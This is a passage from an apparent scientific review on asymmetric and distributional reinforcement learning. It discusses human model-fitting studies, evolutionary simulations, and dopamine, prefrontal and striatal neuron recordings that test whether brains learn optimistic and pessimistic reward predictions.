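Another rival account keeps a single learning rate and changes the reward. Neurons in many brain areas respond less and less to further increases in a stimulus, a pattern that a formula called divisive normalisation describes well. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, applied the formula to rewards:

U(R) = Rⁿ/(σⁿ + Rⁿ).

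With n = 2, the curve bends upwards for small rewards and downwards for large ones, and σ sets where the change happens. For σ = 20, a sure 20 cents has a utility of 0.5, and an even chance of 40 cents or nothing has an average utility of 0.4, so the agent takes the sure payment. For σ = 60, the utilities are 0.10 and 0.15, so it takes the gamble. The agent is indifferent at σ ≈ 28.

Louie simulated 50 such agents in the slot-machine task and fitted the two-rate model to their choices. The model fitted well, and the estimated learning rates were unequal and closely tracked each agent's risk aversion, even though every agent had used only one rate. A strong correlation between κ and risk aversion, such as the 0.90 in the human data, is therefore not enough to show that people learn asymmetrically.

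However, the slot-machine experiment did test normalised coding, as long as σ stays constant. The payoffs were only 0, 20 and 40 cents, so all that matters about a utility function is the ratio, a, of the utility of 40 cents to that of 20. The utility model of Niv and colleagues left this ratio free. Louie's formula gives a = 1.6 with σ = 20 and a ≈ 3.1 with σ = 60, both of which their model allowed. The model with unequal learning rates did better for 15 of 16 people. This argument does not cover versions in which σ adapts to recent rewards, and it is weaker for the dystonia study, where the utility model did nearly as well.

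A new experiment could distinguish between the accounts by adding the same amount to every payoff. This would not change the choices of an agent that transforms its TD errors, but an agent with σ = 60 would switch from the gamble to the sure payment if every payoff rose by 100.

### From a good fit to a mechanism

Model fitting can show that one rule predicts a person's choices better than the other rules tested. It can also measure differences between people, or between patients and controls, using a parameter with a clear meaning, such as κ. But which rule predicts best depends on which rules are compared. The card-game study compared five models, and its result could change with the addition of a sixth that includes a repetition trace.

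The slot-machine data also cannot distinguish a kink at zero from a smooth curve, because many different functions f give the same value at even odds. Wins and losses were equally far from the mean, so the data cannot show whether participants disliked variation itself or only bad outcomes. Mahajan and Seymour regard unequal learning rates as a compelling account of how people learn about variance, but argue that a definition of risk for safety should focus on the worst outcomes. Testing whether people treat risk this way would require gambles with rare large losses, and many trials for participants to experience them.

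Brain imaging adds little evidence about which of several similar learning rules people use. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, found that even gross errors in estimating a participant's learning rate hardly change the imaging results. This is reassuring for researchers who only want to locate a TD error in the brain, but it also means that a brain area whose activity matches one learning rule will usually match several similar ones. Shen and colleagues concluded from their scans that the brain needs no separate representation of variance to be sensitive to risk. Their model shows that a learner can be sensitive to risk without such a representation, but the scans cannot establish that people learn this way. Niv and colleagues left open the possibility that the brain learns means and risks separately and combines them in the accumbens.

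Prediction errors may also affect choices directly, not only by changing learned values. A theory of learning in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, predicts that positive errors make people seek risk and negative errors make them avoid it. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) report behavioural evidence for this link in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*. The two-rate model omits this direct effect, so fitting it to people's choices could make the effect look like a difference in learning rates.

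Evidence for a proposed mechanism is stronger when altering the mechanism changes people's choices. The dystonia study comes closest to this because it starts from a known mutation, but it compares two groups of people and does not alter anyone's synapses.

### Does asymmetric learning pay?

If people do learn asymmetrically, they learn the wrong averages, but this bias can still lead to better choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two gambles that each pay 10 or nothing, with slightly different chances of winning. The table shows how often the agent picks the better gamble at T = 1 once its values have settled, calculated with the earlier formula for subjective probabilities.

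| Chances of winning | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0 | κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 80% and 90% | 86% | 73% | 60% |

Optimism widens the gap between the two values when wins are rare, and pessimism widens it when wins are common. A wider gap leads a softmax agent to make fewer mistakes. The agent could get the same benefit by lowering its temperature, so the advantage depends on how noisy its choices are.

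In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024), Homma and Takezawa simulated the evolution of learning rates over 5,000 generations. Agents passed on their two learning rates and their temperature, and those with higher rewards left more offspring. Each task offered a safer and a riskier option with normally distributed payoffs. The learning rate for negative errors evolved to between 0.63 and 0.93 when the safer option had the higher average payoff, and usually to below 0.25 when the riskier option did.

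A low learning rate for negative errors stops an agent from abandoning a good but variable option after one bad outcome. The learning rate for positive errors changed less when the safer option was better, and stayed close to its starting average of 0.5. In many tasks where the riskier option was better and payoffs were positive, evolution also favoured noisier choices. An agent that always chose the option it currently valued most could settle on the safer option after one small reward and never discover that the riskier one was better.

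In further simulations, each agent faced four tasks during its life. If at least one of them rewarded risk, the learning rate for positive errors evolved on average to be higher than the rate for negative ones. This asymmetry remained when Homma and Takezawa repeated the simulations with a heritable tendency to repeat choices. Despite the asymmetry, the evolved agents still learned to choose the safer option where it yielded more reward.

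Hoxha and colleagues compared how positivity bias and gradual repetition evolve in a wide range of simulated environments. The bias was evolutionarily stable in many of them, while repetition emerged less systematically. Stability here means that selection preserves the bias in a population, not that biased individuals perform more steadily or earn less variable rewards.

These simulations answer the objection that evolution would have removed asymmetric learning, but they cannot show that people learn this way. They also do not explain why the slot-machine players gave more weight to negative errors. Whether agents evolve to weight positive or negative errors more depends on the tasks they face, and nobody knows which mixture of tasks shaped human learning.

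## Recordings from neurons: unequal responses to positive and negative errors

A brain scan averages the activity of many thousands of neurons, so it cannot show whether individual cells respond differently to positive and negative errors. Electrodes can record cells one at a time. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in mice differ in how strongly they weight positive errors relative to negative ones. They explained these differences with distributional reinforcement learning, an idea from machine learning.

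### Many predictors instead of one

A distributional agent keeps many value estimates for the same state. If each estimate has its own κ, each settles at a different expectile. The table shows what three such predictors would learn about three payoffs.

| Payoff | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0 | κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 or 0, equal chance | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 25 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 | 1.92 | 5 | 10.71 |

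All three payoffs have a mean of 5, so the middle predictor has the same value for each. The values of the outer two predictors distinguish the payoffs because they are equal for the sure payment, equally far from the mean for the coin, and unequally far from it for the long shot. With enough predictors, the values describe the whole distribution. Researchers call the predictors above the mean optimistic and those below it pessimistic.

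A single payoff now produces a different error for each predictor. If the agent has learned about the coin and then unexpectedly receives 5, the error is +2.5 for the pessimistic predictor, 0 for the neutral one and −2.5 for the optimistic one. If neurons work this way, the same reward should excite some error-signalling cells and suppress others.

Expectiles are harder to learn in tasks with several steps. If the predictor with κ = 0.5 used its own value of the next state in its target, it would learn the nested value of two coins, 5, instead of the expectile of their total, 6.67. Distributional algorithms avoid this by drawing a random sample from the next state's distribution. Stored expectiles can't serve as these samples, since the coin never pays 2.5 or 7.5, so the agent first has to reconstruct the distribution from them. *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement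 learning* (2021) objects that each unit would need access to the states of the others, and that it is unclear how real neural circuits could do this. The mouse experiments described here avoid the problem because each trial has at most one reward.

### Dopamine neurons in mice

Dopamine neurons typically fire faster when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. Dabney and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in these neurons. In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The data included 40 neurons from five mice. The original experimenters had made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light so that they could identify these neurons by their responses to flashes.

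The average reward was about 5.2 microlitres. Given the probabilities of the seven sizes, a predictor with κ = 0.5 would learn a value of about 3.3, and one with κ = −0.5 would learn about 7.8. A reward of 5 microlitres significantly excited 13 of the 40 cells and significantly suppressed 10, whereas standard TD learning predicts almost no response to it.

For each cell, the researchers estimated a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from suppression to excitation. They chose the size that maximized the number of positive responses to larger rewards plus negative responses to smaller ones. Estimates from one random half of the trials correlated at 0.58 with estimates from the other half, so the differences between cells were not just noise. These differences also appeared within the mouse with the most recorded cells.

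To measure asymmetry, the researchers fitted one straight line to each cell's responses above its reversal point and another to those below it. The upper slope divided by the sum of the two slopes gives τ, which equals (1 − κ)/2. The average τ was 0.48, or κ = 0.04, but individual cells differed reliably.

If these slopes determine what each predictor learns, cells that respond more steeply to positive errors should have higher reversal points. They did, and the correlation was strong. The researchers estimated the slopes and the reversal points from separate trials, because a mistake in locating the reversal point would also distort the slopes. Fitting straight lines to curved responses can also create a false correlation, but the correlation remained when they fitted curves.

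The balanced average may explain why Niv and colleagues saw no asymmetry in the human accumbens. If some cells respond more strongly to positive errors and others to negative ones, a scan that adds up their effects could look symmetric.

Dabney and colleagues then tried to recover the reward distribution from the cells. They treated each cell's reversal point as the expectile for its τ and searched for the distribution that best fitted all the reversal points. The recovered distribution reproduced several peaks of the true one, while the same procedure applied to simulated standard TD learning did not. The analysis pooled cells from different mice, so it does not show that any one animal's recorded cells contained the full distribution.

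In another task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. By the earlier formula for subjective probabilities, the predicted value of the 50% odour lies 30% of the way from that of the 10% odour to that of the 90% odour when κ = 0.5, and 70% of the way when κ = −0.5. Of 31 dopamine cells, 10 were significantly more optimistic than the average cell and 9 significantly more pessimistic, compared with about three in total expected by chance. A single attitude to risk for the whole animal could not explain these differences, because it would shift the response to the 50% odour equally in every cell.

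### Scaling and learning in the prefrontal cortex

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in macaques in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*. In their first dataset, two monkeys chose between pictures that indicated different chances of reward. The researchers focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in learning and decisions, where 41 of 213 neurons signalled prediction errors.

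Cortical cells may fire faster after every picture, even a disappointing one, so the researchers defined the reversal point relative to each cell's average response. They measured asymmetry later in the trial, when the monkey learned whether it had won. Reversal point and asymmetry correlated at 0.41. Reversal points also agreed across two sets of pictures, so the cells were probably not just responding to particular images. Two other frontal regions showed no consistent diversity, but they had fewer error-signalling cells, so this is weak evidence against the theory in those regions.

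The mouse and monkey studies interpret responses to cues differently. Dabney and colleagues call a cell optimistic if its response to a 50% cue is close to its response to a 90% cue, which suggests that it assigns the 50% cue a high value. Muller and colleagues call a cell optimistic if only the best cues raise its firing above average, which suggests that its prediction was already high. The right interpretation depends on what the animal expects before the cue appears.

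A neuron that responds asymmetrically to errors also does not necessarily learn asymmetrically. Muller and colleagues distinguish asymmetric scaling, in which a cell's firing exaggerates errors of one sign, from asymmetric learning, in which its value estimate moves further after errors of one sign. The coin gamble with κ = −0.5 illustrates the difference.

| What is asymmetric | Learned value | Response to a win | Response to a loss |
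|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling only | 5 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Learning only | 7.5 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| Both | 7.5 | +3.75 | −3.75 |

The monkeys in the first dataset already knew the pictures too well to show much learning. The researchers therefore used a second dataset, from two other monkeys, in which the values of four cues changed every five to nine trials. After a positive error, an optimistic cell's value estimate should rise quickly, so its next positive error should be much smaller. A pessimistic cell's estimate should adjust faster after negative errors.

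The researchers fitted four models to the firing of 94 cells in the anterior cingulate cortex. The models included asymmetry in learning, asymmetry in scaling, both, or neither. On trials left out of the fitting, the model with both predicted firing best and the model with neither did worst. In 33 cells that met a stricter test for error signals, asymmetry in learning correlated at 0.62 between halves of the data. It also correlated at 0.37 with asymmetry in scaling, which fits the idea that stronger responses cause larger updates, but the asymmetry in learning could also arise separately, at the synapses.

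### Variance in the striatum

*An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues; preprint 2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) studied the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons. Mice learned that some odours predicted no water, some predicted a fixed 4 microlitres, and some predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. Predictors with κ = 0.5, 0 and −0.5 would all learn a value of 4 for the fixed reward, but would learn 3, 4 and 5 respectively for the variable one.

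Two different odours signalled each outcome, so the researchers could separate the effect of variance from that of smell. They recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. The population's activity differed more between an odour that signalled a fixed outcome and one that signalled a variable outcome than between two odours that signalled the same outcome. A classifier trained to distinguish one fixed odour from one variable odour also did better than chance on the other pair.

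To test whether this depends on dopamine, the researchers destroyed many of the dopamine neurons that supply the lower striatum on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On that side, activity distinguished fixed from variable rewards less well, but it still distinguished reward from no reward. The remaining dopamine cells, or signals from the intact side, may have preserved information about the mean reward.

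Lowet and colleagues also proposed how the striatum could produce optimistic and pessimistic predictors. Its two main cell types carry different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2. Positive errors mainly strengthen the inputs to D1 cells, and negative errors mainly strengthen the inputs to D2 cells. In their model, D1 cells therefore learn optimistic values, while D2 cells learn pessimistic ones and fire more when value is low.

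The model predicts that D1 cells represent the variable reward as further from no reward than the fixed reward is, because the variable reward has a value of 5 in these cells and the fixed reward has a value of 4. It predicts the opposite in D2 cells, where the variable reward has a value of 3. Imaging of about 2,000 cells in eight mice confirmed both predictions. The researchers also used light to activate or silence each cell type just before the reward. The model fitted the resulting changes in licking best, though a version with quantiles instead of expectiles did almost as well.

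### From many values to one choice

An animal's attitude to risk depends on how the rest of its brain combines the predictors, so unequal weights in single cells or a code for variance need not make it risk-averse or risk-seeking. An agent that averages the predictions 2.5, 5 and 7.5 values the coin at 5 and is risk-neutral. Using only the pessimistic predictor would make it risk-averse, and using only the optimistic one would make it risk-seeking.

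Changing only the weights can produce intermediate attitudes to risk. With 60% of the weight on the pessimistic predictor and 20% on each of the others, the agent values the coin at 4. A researcher who saw only this valuation would infer κ = 0.2, although none of the agent's predictors has that κ. The κ values that researchers fitted to human choices could therefore reflect how people combine several learned values, as well as how they learn each one.

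Artificial distributional agents often ignore the spread of the learned distribution when they act. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agents in several influential studies chose actions by the distribution's mean. Predicting whole distributions improved their performance mainly by training their networks to distinguish situations with the same mean. The mice in the striatum experiment also licked equally in anticipation of fixed and variable rewards, even though their neurons distinguished the two. This is only indirect evidence that the mice were risk-neutral, because licking is not a choice between options.

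A plain average of expectiles is not always neutral either. For the long shot in the first table, the three predictors average 5.88, but the true mean is 5. An agent using this average would therefore prefer the long shot to a sure 5.5. An average of evenly spaced quantiles approaches the true mean as their number grows. Lowet and colleagues compared licking with a model that averages all the predictors, and skewed rewards would be a useful test of that model.

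The weights could also change from moment to moment. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) presents a model in which dopamine at the time of choice amplifies whichever striatal pathway best suits the environment. An animal with this mechanism could become bolder without relearning any values.

### Other explanations of the recordings

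Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, explain the mouse dopamine data without assuming that unequal responses cause unequal learning. They asked which set of neurons would convey the most information about rewards for a limited number of spikes. In their solution, each cell has an S-shaped response curve. Cells that respond only to large rewards fire rarely, so they can have a higher maximum rate within this limit. Their resting rate lies low on the curve, where the curve is getting steeper, so the slope is greater above the reversal point than below it. In cells with low reversal points, the resting rate lies higher, where the curve flattens. This produces the correlation that Dabney and colleagues found.

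The efficient code also predicts patterns that the two-slope rule alone does not. Among 39 of the same mouse cells, those with higher reversal points had higher maximum responses (correlation 0.64) and shallower response curves (correlation −0.55). In recordings from two macaques, 31 of 40 dopamine cells had steeper response curves when rewards clustered around the middle of three sizes than when all three were equally likely.

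The two accounts are compatible, because an efficient code still requires some way to position each neuron's response curve. Schütt and colleagues show that asymmetric updates much like those of distributional learning can do this, with further rules to adjust each cell's slope and maximum rate. Efficient coding may therefore explain the shape of the curves, while asymmetric learning explains their positions.

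The normalised rewards that Louie proposed for human choices could also produce the mouse results if cells differ in the reward size at which their responses level off. Adding the same amount of water to every reward would help to test this. After relearning, a cell that transforms errors should keep its two slopes and shift its reversal point by the added amount, while the slopes of a cell that normalises rewards should change. Louie's simulated agents appeared to have two learning rates when they had only one, so evidence for asymmetric learning, such as that of Muller and colleagues, does not by itself rule out normalisation.

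The local code mentioned earlier is another possibility. Schütt and colleagues describe its cells as having S-shaped responses to reward and different TD-learning parameters, so that together they represent both the size and timing of future rewards. Tasks with several steps could help distinguish this code from those in which cells need information about one another's predictions.

The striatum does not need a full set of expectiles to encode variance. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes a model in which the D1 and D2 pathways together learn only the mean and the average deviation from it. The fixed and variable rewards in the mouse task differed in spread, but both were symmetric. Comparing distributions with the same mean and spread but different skew would better show whether the striatum encodes more than these two quantities.

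Some differences between dopamine cells may have nothing to do with reward distributions. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that separate populations carry different mixtures of information about reward and behaviour. To address this, Matias (2025), in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*, identified where the recorded cells send their signals. Cells that project to the lateral accumbens shell or broadly across the striatum differed in a way that fits a quantile code. If the cells do use such a code, each predictor learns mainly from the sign of an error, and the two-slope rule describes only part of the mechanism.

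The most direct test would be to manipulate the errors. Dabney and colleagues predict that activating only the optimistic dopamine cells during learning would alter the learned distribution and, as a result, the animal's behaviour. The closest evidence so far comes from lesions of the habenula, a region that helps signal when outcomes are worse than expected. According to the 2020 review by Lowet and colleagues, these lesions mainly weaken dopamine responses to negative errors and make animals more optimistic in seeking rewards. But a lesion affects many cells at once, so it cannot show that the animal's optimism comes from changes in particular predictors.
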